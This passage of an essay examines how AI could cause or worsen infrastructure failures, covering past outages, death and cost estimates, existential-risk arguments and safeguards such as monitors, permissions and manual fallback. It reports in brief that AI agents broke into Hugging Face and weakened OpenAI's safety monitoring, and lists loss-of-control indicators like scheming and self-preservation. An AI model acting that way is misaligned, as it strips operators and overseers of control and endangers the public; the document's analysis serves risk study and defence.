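| Communications | Rogers outage, Canada, 2022 | None confirmed | Over 12 million customers | C$142 million | About a day |
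| Finance | TSB bank computer migration, UK, 2018 | None | Up to 5.2 million customers | £330 million | About eight months |

In a common-mode failure, one fault disables many systems at once. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers around the world, crashing 8.5 million Windows machines. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Customers can therefore take much longer to recover than the supplier takes to correct its software.

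An error during a network upgrade at Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, brought down both mobile and internet service because they shared a core network. Many of the engineers who had to fix the outage relied on Rogers for their own phone and internet access.

The Iberian blackout was a different kind of cascade from the one in 2003. European grid operators found that excessively high voltage caused generators to disconnect, which raised the voltage further. Spain lost about 15 gigawatts of generation within seconds. Power was back in less than a day, partly because little equipment was damaged and France and Morocco could supply electricity for the restart.

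### Why the estimates differ

Deaths from an outage are hard to count because death certificates seldom mention it. Officials usually count deaths that a doctor or coroner has linked to the event. Statisticians instead estimate excess deaths, which is the number of deaths that occurred minus the number expected in a normal period.

Puerto Rico's official death count after Hurricane Maria was 64 for almost a year. A household survey by Harvard researchers suggested 4,645 deaths, but with a range from about 800 to 8,500. A later George Washington University study estimated 2,975 excess deaths over about five months, and the government adopted that figure. None of these figures separates deaths caused by the blackout from those caused by wind, floods and blocked roads.

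Official death counts can be much lower than estimates of excess deaths. The Texas health department counted 246 deaths from the February 2021 winter storm, while BuzzFeed News, working with statisticians, estimated about 700 excess deaths, with a range from 426 to 978. For the 2003 blackout, the epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated 90 excess deaths in New York City, where official accounts attributed only a handful to the outage.

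Excess deaths are a poor measure of the toll of a short disaster, though they work better for a long one. In a region that normally has 500 deaths a day, chance alone will often move the number up or down by 20 or more, so an outage that killed 30 people in a day would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The low count for Spain and Portugal may be too low, but it would be hard to tell by how much from a single day's mortality figures.

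Cost estimates differ mainly in what they include. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas valued the electricity Texans went without at about $4.3 billion, but cited estimates of $80 billion to $130 billion for the whole disaster, which include burst pipes and other damage from the cold. The smaller figure is closer to the cost of the outage alone, but it is probably too low, since some pipes would not have burst in heated homes.

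Other damage estimates are incomplete or vary widely. The $5.4 billion estimate for the CrowdStrike outage, from the insurance firm Parametrix, covers only Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft. The £92 million estimate for WannaCry is mostly the cost of IT work after the attack, and a later study valued lost hospital activity at only £5.9 million. For the blackout in Spain, the main employers' federation estimated losses of €1.6 billion, while analysts at RBC, a Canadian bank, estimated up to €4.5 billion. Estimates made within days of a failure often count every missed sale as a loss, although people may buy the same things a week later.

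### How large an AI-caused failure could be

If an AI caused one of these outages, it would presumably do about as much damage as the actual cause did. Judging by these cases, a serious failure lasting hours or a few days costs between about $100 million and several billion dollars and kills between zero and a few hundred people. The higher death tolls came from severe weather, contaminated water or crashes. Several of the failures would meet the lower legal thresholds for catastrophe, but even the deaths after Hurricane Maria were less than a thousandth of the 10 million that Bostrom and Ćirković considered clearly enough for a global catastrophe.

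The Boeing 737 MAX is the closest precedent for a fatal error by an automatic controller. On two flights, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings, and the pilots could not overcome it. The software was conventional and, as far as anyone knows, did what its designers had specified. The crashes were more than four months apart, so there was time to ground the fleet after the first, but Boeing and regulators did not do so until after the second.

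Automated errors at financial firms have unfolded even faster. In August 2012, faulty trading software at the US firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and lost the company more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Staff were at work and could have switched it off, but they did not understand quickly enough what was happening. An AI with a similar fault in a physical system would be acting on a slower process, and separate safety equipment would limit what it could do.

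An AI-caused failure could be worse than anything in the table for two reasons. First, it could last longer. The deaths in Puerto Rico came during months without reliable power, and an outage might last longer than usual if staff could no longer run the equipment without AI or could not tell which of its settings to trust. Second, a shared flaw could affect many regions at once. The CrowdStrike outage is the nearest example, and it was comparatively mild because power and water mostly kept working. The calculation for the fifty waterworks shows how a long record of separate, minor failures could precede a much larger one.

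Future blackouts could be larger than any on record, since a few decades of records can easily miss the worst ones. Valdez and colleagues note that blackout sizes roughly follow a power law, so very large blackouts are rare but much more common than they would be under a bell curve. If blackouts ten times as large were ten times as rare, for instance, the larger ones would do as much total damage over time as the smaller ones.

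Still, the trillion-dollar scenarios go far beyond the evidence. In the blackout scenario that Stix and colleagues costed, between 82 million and 246 million megawatt-hours of demand go unmet, compared with roughly 1 million in the 2021 Texas blackout. An AI failure would have to be around 80 to 250 times as large as the Texas one, affecting two continents and lasting three months. Puerto Rico's outage lasted for months, and CrowdStrike's update reached most of the world in just over an hour, but no recorded failure has been both that long and that widespread.

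## Whether an infrastructure catastrophe could become existential

An infrastructure failure could kill millions of people and still leave humanity able to recover, because survivors would have farmland, tools and knowledge, and people elsewhere might be able to help them. It would become existential only if it reached almost everywhere and permanently prevented rebuilding, or if it set off something worse. Researchers have only outlined how this could happen. Indirect routes seem somewhat more plausible. Repeated disruptions could gradually weaken societies, or people could come to depend on AI so heavily that they lose control without any disaster.

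### The escalation chain

Sienicki and Sienicki lay out the direct argument as a chain of events. For infrastructure, it would run roughly like this:

1. AI causes or enables a failure that cuts off essential services over a wide area.
2. The failure spreads to other regions.
3. People try to stop it and fail.
4. The damage becomes large enough to threaten civilisation as a whole.
5. The survivors fail to recover.
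6. The loss becomes permanent.

The steps can overlap, and a disaster might skip some of them, but each needs its own evidence. Past blackouts and software failures show that services can fail over a wide area and that failures spread. Because services came back in every case, these events provide little evidence about failed recovery.

A failure would not easily spread worldwide. When overloaded power lines fail one after another, the cascade stops at the edge of the connected grid, so it can't cross an ocean. A worldwide blackout would need a flaw that many grids share, or attackers who hit many grids at once. Even CrowdStrike's faulty update left power and water mostly unaffected. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, list globally coordinated cyberattacks among four possible causes of a worldwide loss of electricity, but note that such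 attacks have so far been limited in scope.

An infrastructure catastrophe could become existential only if people also failed to stop the AI. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an off switch works only if people notice the danger in time, can reach the machines responsible, and can stop them without creating a greater hazard. The last condition is hard to meet in infrastructure, since disconnecting an AI that runs a grid might cause a blackout. Utilities could fall back on manual control, which worked in Ukraine in 2015, but one whose experienced operators have retired might not manage it on the first day. An existential outcome would still require nearly every utility in the world to keep failing for years, even though their staff would have strong reasons to relearn manual operation.

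In a worldwide disaster, regions would not have the outside aid they usually rely on, and repairs could slow as the disaster went on. Sienicki and Sienicki give the example of a communications failure that hinders emergency coordination, which delays repairs and prolongs the failure. They add that responses can dampen or reinforce a disruption, and that nobody can tell which without studying the particular system.

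### Surviving without modern services

Food would probably be the main problem in a long worldwide blackout. Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how much wheat, maize, rice and soya farmers could grow without electricity or industry. They used global data to work out how yields depend on fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, then calculated yields with those inputs reduced or removed.

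In the first year, farmers would still have enough fuel for their machines but only about a tenth of their usual fertiliser, and yields would fall by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. Once stocks ran out, the losses would grow to between 35% and 48%. Parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia could lose up to 75%. African farms would lose the least, about 26% on average, because many use few industrial inputs now.

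These losses would be terrible but far from extinction. If production of all food fell by 48%, the remaining food would still match today's production per person for more than four billion people. People could also eat much of the maize and soya that now goes to animals. The food might not reach them, though, and the estimate assumes that some transport still works. It also leaves out the loss of improved crop varieties, which probably makes it too optimistic. The model has at least one odd result, a rise in rice yields when farmers use no pesticides, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

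Geography makes extinction even less likely. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 works on which places could best withstand a global catastrophe, and found no place that was resilient to every kind. Large, remote islands that grow their own food generally did well. Australia did well across the widest range of disasters, though it would still need continued trade. Cities would quickly become deadly because they depend on constant deliveries. Some islands, such as Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands, might be able to keep up traditional ways of life.

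The evidence for this is thin, because Jehn and colleagues counted a factor as helpful if a single source linked it to resilience, and they call their choice of countries illustrative. But losing electricity would do the least harm to the people who depend on it least. A blackout doesn't block sunlight or poison the soil, so it has no obvious way to kill people in a farming village that never had reliable electricity.

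Extinction would therefore need a second cause, such as a nuclear war that began because a government mistook an accident for an attack. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that errors in military systems can look deliberate. In that case the infrastructure failure would have contributed to an existential catastrophe, but most of the argument for that outcome would be about the war.

Permanent collapse is easier to imagine than extinction, because it requires only that the survivors never rebuild. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that they probably would rebuild, even after a disaster that killed 99% of people. One of his main worries is that people have already burned much of the easily mined coal that a second industrial revolution might need. This is a serious objection, but survivors would also inherit books, refined metals and working examples of almost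 every machine.

### Would a year without power kill 90% of Americans?

An electromagnetic pulse (EMP) is a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion or solar storm that can damage electrical equipment. Pry (2014), in *Electromagnetic Pulse*, gave Congress the most alarming figure in this debate, saying that such an event "could kill 9 of 10 Americans through starvation, disease, and societal collapse". Peter Vincent Pry was a former chief of staff of the EMP Commission, which Congress had set up to study the threat.

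The figure is hard to trace because its supporters tend to cite one another. In October 2017, Pry and the commission's former chairman, William Graham, gave Congress the 90% figure by quoting Henry Cooper, a former head of the US missile defence programme. Asia Times reported that Cooper's source was testimony the commission had given more than eight years earlier. According to Power Magazine, James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told senators there were two estimates, two-thirds and 90%, and credited the commission's 2008 report. Yet in The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*, a commission member named Wood gives its estimate as "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more".

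Weiss and Weiss reported in *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* (2019) that they could find no published model behind the 90% figure and could not confirm a primary source for it.

The earliest traceable source for the 90% figure seems to be a July 2008 House Armed Services Committee hearing, published as *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). Representative Roscoe Bartlett described *One Second After*, a then-unpublished novel in which 90% of Americans are dead a year after an EMP attack. He asked whether this was realistic, and Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range."

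Graham said there was no experience of a country of 300 million people losing its infrastructure, but he reasoned that Americans had once lived without it and that about 30 million could probably survive "as a basically rural economy".

Graham's reasoning, which gives a death toll of about 90%, relies on a weak guess about how many people the land could support. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, but its farms could have fed more. Wood compared the aftermath to the 1880s instead, when the country had at least 50 million people. By Graham's reasoning, that would mean about 83% dead. Moersdorf and colleagues estimate that North American crop yields would fall by about 30% in the first year, so a crop shortage alone could not kill 90% of people within that year.

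Graham's argument has some merit. Most Americans today lack the horses and hand tools that Americans had in 1860, and the skills to use them. Even with grain in the fields, many people could die from dirty water, lack of medicine or a failure to move food into cities. A full year without power across the country could plausibly kill tens of millions. But 90% is an upper guess that nobody has supported with a calculation, and people who repeat it often drop the "up to".

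The figure also depends on an outage much worse than anything AI has been shown to cause. Graham told the committee that the 2003 blackout ended within about two days because protective equipment worked and nothing was damaged, whereas an EMP would damage that equipment everywhere at once. An AI that sent bad commands might leave most of a grid's equipment intact, in which case operators could restart the grid.

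Even if the 90% figure were right, humanity would not go extinct. About 34 million Americans would survive, along with the roughly 96% of humanity who live in other countries. A 90% death rate worldwide would leave about 800 million people, close to the world's population in 1750. Pry's description of EMP as an existential threat makes sense only if he meant a threat to the existence of the United States.

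### Slow weakening instead of one disaster

Ord thinks of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view and proposes an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis. In this hypothesis, AI causes a series of smaller harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and economic shocks. A society can survive each one, but together they weaken the institutions and systems it needs to cope. Eventually a modest shock that it would once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

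The hypothesis depends on whether harm accumulates faster than people can repair it. Suppose that a country's resilience starts at 100, each serious disruption removes five points, and repairs can restore up to ten points a year. With two disruptions a year, the country stays at 100. With three, it loses five points a year and is down to 40 after 12 years. A shock that requires a resilience of 50 to survive would then bring the country down, and people would blame that shock rather than the 12 years of decline.

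Three disruptions a year may not be enough in reality, because people learn from disasters. If every blackout led engineers to fix the weakness that caused it, resilience could rise over time. The hypothesis requires disruptions that people fail to learn from, or that damage the institutions they would use to learn. Loss of trust is a plausible example of such damage, since a government that people no longer believe will struggle to manage the next emergency.

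A stronger objection is that wearing a society down explains why it might collapse but not why it could never recover. Kasirzadeh defines the hypothesis to include an "unrecoverable collapse" and sets aside the question of where the critical thresholds lie. Decline would also have to happen in most of the world at once, or healthier countries could help the ones that collapsed. The argument still makes a severe catastrophe more plausible than it looks from any single incident.

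A related argument gives infrastructure accidents a more explicit role. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, asks how AI could lead to existential catastrophe in a world where no single actor dominates, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent tries to seize everything. These assumptions rule out the usual stories of AI takeover. In such a world, the argument makes three claims:

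- **Harms:** AI causes several distinct kinds of harm.
- **Interaction:** the harms make one another much worse, so that the total is far greater than the sum of the parts.
- **Catastrophe:** the total is large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

The claim that AI will cause several kinds of harm is the easiest to accept. Accidents in infrastructure count only if AI makes them worse than they would have been without it, and Bales gives two ways this could happen. AI might make more mistakes than people but be cheap enough that companies use it anyway. Or it might make fewer mistakes but cause larger accidents, because it connects systems that used to fail separately. The second possibility fits the evidence on common-mode failures well.

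Failures could also plausibly make each other worse. A cyberattack on hospitals would do more harm during an epidemic, and disinformation about which water is safe to drink would do more harm during a water failure, but it is unclear how much more. Bales mentions the WannaCry attack, which cost England's health service £92 million. A hundred such attacks in a year would cost £9.2 billion if they did not interact. Interactions would have to multiply that cost by roughly 800 to reach the $10 trillion that Bostrom and Ćirković thought clearly large enough for a global catastrophe. Even a global catastrophe can be recoverable.

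Bales deliberately focuses on ways things could go wrong and leaves out most of AI's benefits, such as better cyberdefence. That is a reasonable way to look for possible failures, and Bales does not claim that a polycrisis is likely. But because of this omission, the argument can't be used to estimate how likely one is. Better forecasting, faster repairs and stronger defences could also interact and reduce several harms at once.

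### Losing control without a disaster

People might also lose control of their future while infrastructure keeps working. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual version in which institutions hand important decisions to AI, people lose the ability to challenge or change those decisions, and finally they have no realistic way to regain control. Each handover might be sensible by itself.

People could begin to lose control of infrastructure at a utility whose skilled operators have all retired. Managers would still have the legal right to switch the AI off, but they would never do so because it would cut power to a city.

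If a city's utility workers lost the skills to run it without AI, the city would be dangerously dependent, but its people could still vote, change the utility's rules or hire people to relearn the work. People already depend completely on electricity without having lost control of their future to it. The dependence on AI could become existential only if similar losses happened in politics, business and defence, and people had no way left to reverse them.

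*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that this incentive will weaken as AI replaces people in those roles. If so, the institutions that would need to reverse the dependence on AI would have less reason to do it. The best reply is that people would notice and could use the power they still had to set rules early. Both sides are speculating, since no society has yet gone through such a change.

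This route does not depend on blackouts or failed recovery, so preventing every infrastructure disaster would do nothing to stop it. Prevention might even make it more likely, because reliable AI gives people fewer reasons to keep a fallback.

### How much the difference should count

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for treating existential catastrophes as a special case. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He believed the difference between the two wars was much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old, the Earth could remain habitable for at least another billion years, and extinction would take away all of that future.

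Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested a version of this comparison in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, in which 80% of people die instead of 99%. Most participants did not share Parfit's judgement, but many more did when the researchers asked them to imagine that the survivors would have a long and very good future. People therefore seem to disagree partly because they expect different futures.

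Bostrom turned the same idea into a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He offered it as a guide for people acting from concern for humanity as a whole, not as an absolute principle.

In the earlier example with invented probabilities, a recoverable civilisation-scale catastrophe had a 9.9% chance and an existential one had a 0.1% chance. A better way of restarting power grids might halve the first figure and leave the second unchanged. A strict follower of maxipok would see no value in it, even though it might save hundreds of millions of lives. Someone who looked only at the share of catastrophes that were existential would think things had become worse, because that share would rise from 1% to about 2%.

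Recoverable disasters probably make existential ones somewhat more likely, for example by causing wars or weakening the institutions that govern AI. A defender of maxipok could give this as a reason to prevent them. But that argument makes the value of preventing a blackout depend on a speculative chain of later events, when the deaths it would cause are already a good reason to prevent it.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even though it counts only the present generation. They suggest that the United States could cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points by spending less than $400 billion over a decade. If such a catastrophe would kill 60% of 330 million Americans, this reduction in risk would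 save about 200,000 lives on average, at roughly $2 million each. US agencies routinely approve safety rules that cost several times as much per life saved.

The same method works for an infrastructure disaster that nobody considers existential. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* puts the cost of protecting the US grid against solar storms and EMP at roughly $20 billion, and notes that adding protection against cyberattacks would cost more. If the government values a life at $10 million, the $20 billion is worth spending to save 2,000 lives on average. Suppose a year without power would kill 10% of Americans, a much lower figure than Pry's. The protection would then be worth its cost if it reduced the chance of such an outage by about 1 in 17,000.

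Shulman and Thornley also argue that concern for the distant future, taken to its conclusion, could justify enormous sacrifices now for tiny reductions in existential risk, which voters would not accept. They think voters would accept a policy based on cost-benefit analysis, and that it would reduce existential risk by almost as much. Cost-benefit analysis still needs a probability, and nobody has a reliable one for AI disasters, but it avoids having to estimate the chance that humanity never recovers, which is even less certain.

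Other critics think that talk of existential risk does harm. In a 2023 statement, the AI researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell argued that focusing on hypothetical dangers distracts from how AI companies are harming people now, such as by exploiting workers and concentrating power. Some people worried about existential risk have invited this criticism. Kasirzadeh recalls that Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own.

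There is some evidence against the view that concern about existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found that reading about existential risk did not make participants less worried about immediate harms. But the experiments measured opinions, and existential risk could still compete with immediate harms for limited government and research funding.

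Large infrastructure disasters could easily be neglected in this dispute, because they are neither a harm that AI is doing today nor a likely cause of extinction. Cost-benefit analysis seems the best of the three approaches for these disasters, since the expected deaths are reason enough to act.

### Would a recoverable disaster make AI safer?

Some people expect a "warning shot", a disaster bad enough to make governments and companies take AI safety seriously, but not existential. They assume that a disruption leaves a society better prepared, which is almost the reverse of Kasirzadeh's hypothesis.

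Past accidents give some support to the idea that disasters prompt stronger safeguards. Within nine months of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the US nuclear industry set up an organisation to inspect its own plants. The 2003 blackout led Congress to pass a law in 2005 that made the previously voluntary reliability standards for the power grid mandatory. Graham told the 2008 hearing that people rarely prepare for an unusual disaster, but that once one happens "there tends to be a massive response".

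People sometimes ignore the warning from a smaller disaster, as happened in Texas. After a freeze knocked out power plants in 1989, state officials recommended that companies protect their equipment from the cold, but many did not. Another freeze caused blackouts in February 2011, and federal investigators made similar recommendations, which again were not mandatory. The state passed a law requiring power companies to prepare for winter only after the much deadlier blackouts of 2021. The first Boeing 737 MAX crash was also a warning that went unheeded, and a second crash followed.

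A disaster can also lead to the wrong response. Germany sped up the closure of its nuclear plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, and burned more coal as a result. Economists have estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

The 2003 blackout seems to have led to reform because it was too large to ignore, its cause was clear and experts had already designed a remedy. In Texas, the remedy was equally clear, but companies would have had to pay for it and the earlier disasters were small enough to forget. Even if it were clear whom an AI disaster had harmed, there might be no obvious remedy, because researchers do not yet know how to make an AI agent reliably stay within its authority.

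People also have to recognise the warning. The IST researchers think that a loss of control would probably develop gradually, and that companies often dismiss early signs as "glitches". They have proposed five levels of severity to help policymakers decide when to step in. Between levels three and four, people may begin to lose the ability to reverse what is happening, so a warning that arrives only at level four may come too late.

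The response to the incidents of 2026 has so far been modest. OpenAI began rewriting its safety policy in the weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and outside evaluators agreed to investigate some of Anthropic's incidents. New York's reporting requirement for utilities gives regulators information but doesn't limit which equipment an AI may control, and it was not a response to a particular incident.

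Many people blamed the November outages on AI before the causes were known, which shows how easily people could learn the wrong lesson from a failure. If critics blame AI for enough ordinary failures, officials may be slower to believe them when AI is the cause. The opposite mistake is just as possible, because a utility that overlooked an AI error could attribute the failure to a faulty sensor or a tired operator in its records, and nobody outside the company would know there had been a warning.

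## Safeguards that keep failures small and recoverable

A utility can limit what an AI may do, detect a wrong action, stop it before it does much harm, and restore service afterwards. Each safeguard works against some causes of failure and misses others, so a utility needs several. Engineers already understand most of these safeguards, because utilities needed protection from faulty controllers and tired operators long before AI.

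The most detailed official advice is the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners, which sets out four principles for owners and operators:

- Understand AI and its particular risks, and train staff to check what it produces.
- Consider whether the plant needs AI at all, since an established tool might do the job with less complexity.
- Establish governance and assurance, which means clear roles, testing and audits.
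- Embed oversight and failsafe practices, so that people can monitor the AI and the plant can run without it.

The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI may not be reliable enough for critical industrial decisions and can invent plausible but false answers. The advice is sound, but it is voluntary. It is also hard to apply because many decisions affect safety without anyone calling them safety decisions. For example, the timing of filling a water tank may seem to affect only pumping costs, but a town could run out of water if the tank isn't filled before the morning peak.

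| Purpose | Safeguard | Works best against | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Narrow permissions | Unsanctioned actions; attacks on the plant's AI | Errors within the AI's authority; attackers using their own AI |
| Limit | Hard limits on commands | Extreme commands, whatever their cause | Permitted commands at the wrong time; failure to act |
| Limit | Staged deployment | Errors that appear early | Errors that need rare conditions |
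| Limit | Diverse suppliers | One flaw hitting many plants | Flaws that different models share |
| Detect | Separate sensors and logs | All four causes, if somebody is watching | Harm that happens faster than people respond |
| Stop | Independent safety system | The physical hazards it was designed for | Harm from losing the service |
| Restore | Manual operation | Failures in slow processes | Processes too fast for people; lost skills |
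| Restore | Backups and restart plans | Long outages | Deaths and damage before the restart |

### Limiting what the AI may do

The surest way to keep an AI agent from changing a pump schedule is to withhold the password it would need. CISA and its partners prefer designs in which a plant sends data to the AI but the AI has no persistent connection back into the plant. The AI can still recommend a bad setting, but a person has to enter it. This safeguard works equally well whether the AI makes a mistake, goes beyond its task or is under an attacker's influence.

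An AI that moves a valve needs access to it, so engineers have to restrict the commands it can send. In the earlier example, a waterworks' tank rises from 2.0 to 2.4 metres in about seven minutes. Suppose the controller rejects any target above 2.5 metres and any increase of more than five centimetres in ten minutes. The same rise would then take about 70 minutes, so the operator would have ten times as long to notice a mistake. But the rate limit also slows correct commands, so the AI would have to begin the morning refill by about 4:50 instead of 5:45.

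Staged deployment limits the harm an AI can do while people are still learning how it behaves. CISA and its partners recommend starting on test equipment, moving to more realistic systems that are not in service, and only then trying the AI in the working plant. ENEOS Materials took a similar path, running its AI in a simulator, then using it as an adviser, and then giving it direct control.

A short trial can't rule out frequent failures. If an AI handled the morning refill without a mistake for 35 days, its failure rate could still be as high as 8% (with 95% confidence), or one failure every 12 days. A year without mistakes would lower that limit to about 0.8%, or three failures a year. Even a year-long trial might not test the AI on a burst main or a citywide evacuation.

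A supplier can also stage its updates, for example by sending a new version to two of fifty waterworks and waiting a week before updating the rest. This would contain a flaw like the one in CrowdStrike's update, which crashed computers immediately, but not one that only a heatwave triggers.

Buying from several suppliers reduces the chance that all fifty fail together. But the tests of language models showed that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. A conventional controller is probably a better backup for an AI than a second AI, because it works in a different way. A small utility may also struggle to secure and maintain two AI products.

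### Detecting a wrong action

An operator who sees only the AI's own data will have trouble noticing when that data is wrong. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or what they can see and hear in the plant. They also advise companies to log the AI's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell its commands from a person's. The AI should have no control over those logs or the systems that monitor it, because in two cases OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring.

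Software can watch for unusual commands, but when dangerous commands are rare, most alarms are false. Suppose an AI issues 1,000 commands a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous. A monitor that catches 99% of the dangerous commands and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones would raise about ten false alarms a day and one real alarm about every ten days. Operators would investigate about a hundred false alarms for each real one, and might well stop taking them seriously. The agencies therefore tell owners to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real problems.

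Governments and companies also need to notice patterns across many organisations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. It lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual drift in behaviour. The evidence for these indicators determines a warning level.

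| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or use |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Multiple incidents in use, with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fail, corrections don't work, and harm occurs at scale |

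The incidents of 2026 seem to belong at level 3 or 4, depending on whether level 4 requires one of its indicators or all of them. The scale suits policymakers who want to know whether loss of control is becoming more common. It is less useful to a utility because it combines frequency with severity. For example, a single fatal accident would suggest level 2 because it is isolated, but level 4 because it causes measurable harm. The indicators also leave out ordinary errors, such as trusting a frozen sensor, which could do just as much damage.

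### Stopping it

An independent safety system is the best protection against many physical accidents, because its designers do not have to understand the AI. They only need to know which physical conditions are dangerous, such as a water level above 2.8 metres, whatever the cause. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC that discusses building non-AI safety functions around equipment that an AI controls.

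When losing the service would itself cause harm, the plant should turn off the AI and keep running instead of shutting down. CISA and its partners recommend that owners set thresholds at which a plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control.

A simple rule could prevent most of the dry taps in the earlier examples. If the tank is below 2.3 metres at 5:50 a.m., the ordinary controller takes over and fills it to 2.4 metres. Starting from 2.0 metres, it would finish at about 5:57, three minutes before the peak. The rule works whether the AI missed the refill, misjudged demand or received false data from an attacker. It still depends on a working level sensor and on engineers having foreseen that a low tank at that hour would be a problem.

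Disconnecting a plant may not be enough if the AI runs on someone else's computers or has spread to other systems. For these emergencies, Somani and colleagues at RAND propose that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. Developers would write procedures for escalating an incident, practise them regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Governments would consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns.

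These proposals would have helped in the Medicare case, in which OpenAI's warning sat unread in a public inbox. Containment is the weakest part of the plan because, as RAND's researchers acknowledge, it requires advances in technical AI safety. The proposals are mostly for developers and governments, so a waterworks needs its own version, including a way to disconnect the AI without waiting for the developer.

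### Restoring service

Manual operation works only if staff keep in practice, and CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI may erode their skills. A utility could switch its AI off for one day a month, but if five crews took turns, each would practise only two or three times a year. That might be enough for opening valves at a small waterworks, but it would hardly prepare anyone to keep a distillation column steady.

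Backups help staff recover from subtler failures, such as the changed settings in the second wave of July's attacks on water systems. Operators with a protected copy of the correct settings could spot such changes and restore the originals. The guidance recommends keeping a record of a "known good state" for this purpose.

Power grids need a more elaborate plan because most power stations need electricity to start. Operators begin with a few generators that can start by themselves, use them to start others, and reconnect customers gradually to keep supply and demand in balance. US reliability standards require grid operators to have a restoration plan and to test these generators at least every three years.

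AI could make a restart harder by creating a circular dependence. Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI needs power, water and telecommunications, the same services it is beginning to help run. If engineers needed an AI in a distant data centre to restart the grid, and the data centre needed the grid, neither could start without the other. Backup generators could power the data centre for a while, but a restart plan that works without the AI is safer.

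A plan also has to allow for many failures at once. Suppose a region has five repair crews and each can restore two waterworks a day. A single failed waterworks would be running again within half a day, but fifty would take five days. Towns that expect to borrow their neighbours' crews should check whether the neighbours use the same AI, because both could then need the crews at the same time.

Pendleton and colleagues argue for applying established resilience practices now, before reversing course becomes too costly. They compare AI with the internet, which has exposed utilities to cyberattacks since they began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s. The argument is strongest for manual controls and skilled staff, which cost much less to keep than to rebuild. It is weaker for software that a utility would replace every few years anyway.

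### Is a human in the loop enough?

Companies often say their AI is safe because a human is "in the loop", meaning it can't act until a person approves. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish this from a human "on the loop", who supervises an AI that acts by itself and can step in. They recommend requiring approval for high-consequence decisions, such as how to restore service after an outage. They would accept full automation for balancing electricity within milliseconds, which people are too slow to do, provided that the system's design and safeguards make it safe.

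The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why supervision is harder than it sounds. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts that are too difficult to automate. The operator has to watch a machine that almost always works, although people are bad at staying alert when little happens. When the machine fails, the operator has to take over in an unusual situation, using skills that have faded from lack of practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in operator training.

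In 2009, for example, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft could still fly, but the crew put it into a stall and did not recognise it. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

People also tend to trust automated advice too much, which psychologists call automation bias. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 1999) tested this with students in a simple flight simulation. Some had a highly reliable aid that announced events they needed to respond to. When the aid missed an event, these students caught it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. Students with the aid also often followed wrong advice that their other instruments contradicted.

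Even a qualified person can approve an AI's error. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The experiment deliberately included many wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen in hospitals.

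Operators also need enough time, but in an alarm flood or a fast-moving blackout they may have only seconds for each decision. Nuclear designers in several countries assume that operators will take no effective action in the first 30 minutes of a serious accident, so automatic systems must be able to handle it alone for that long.

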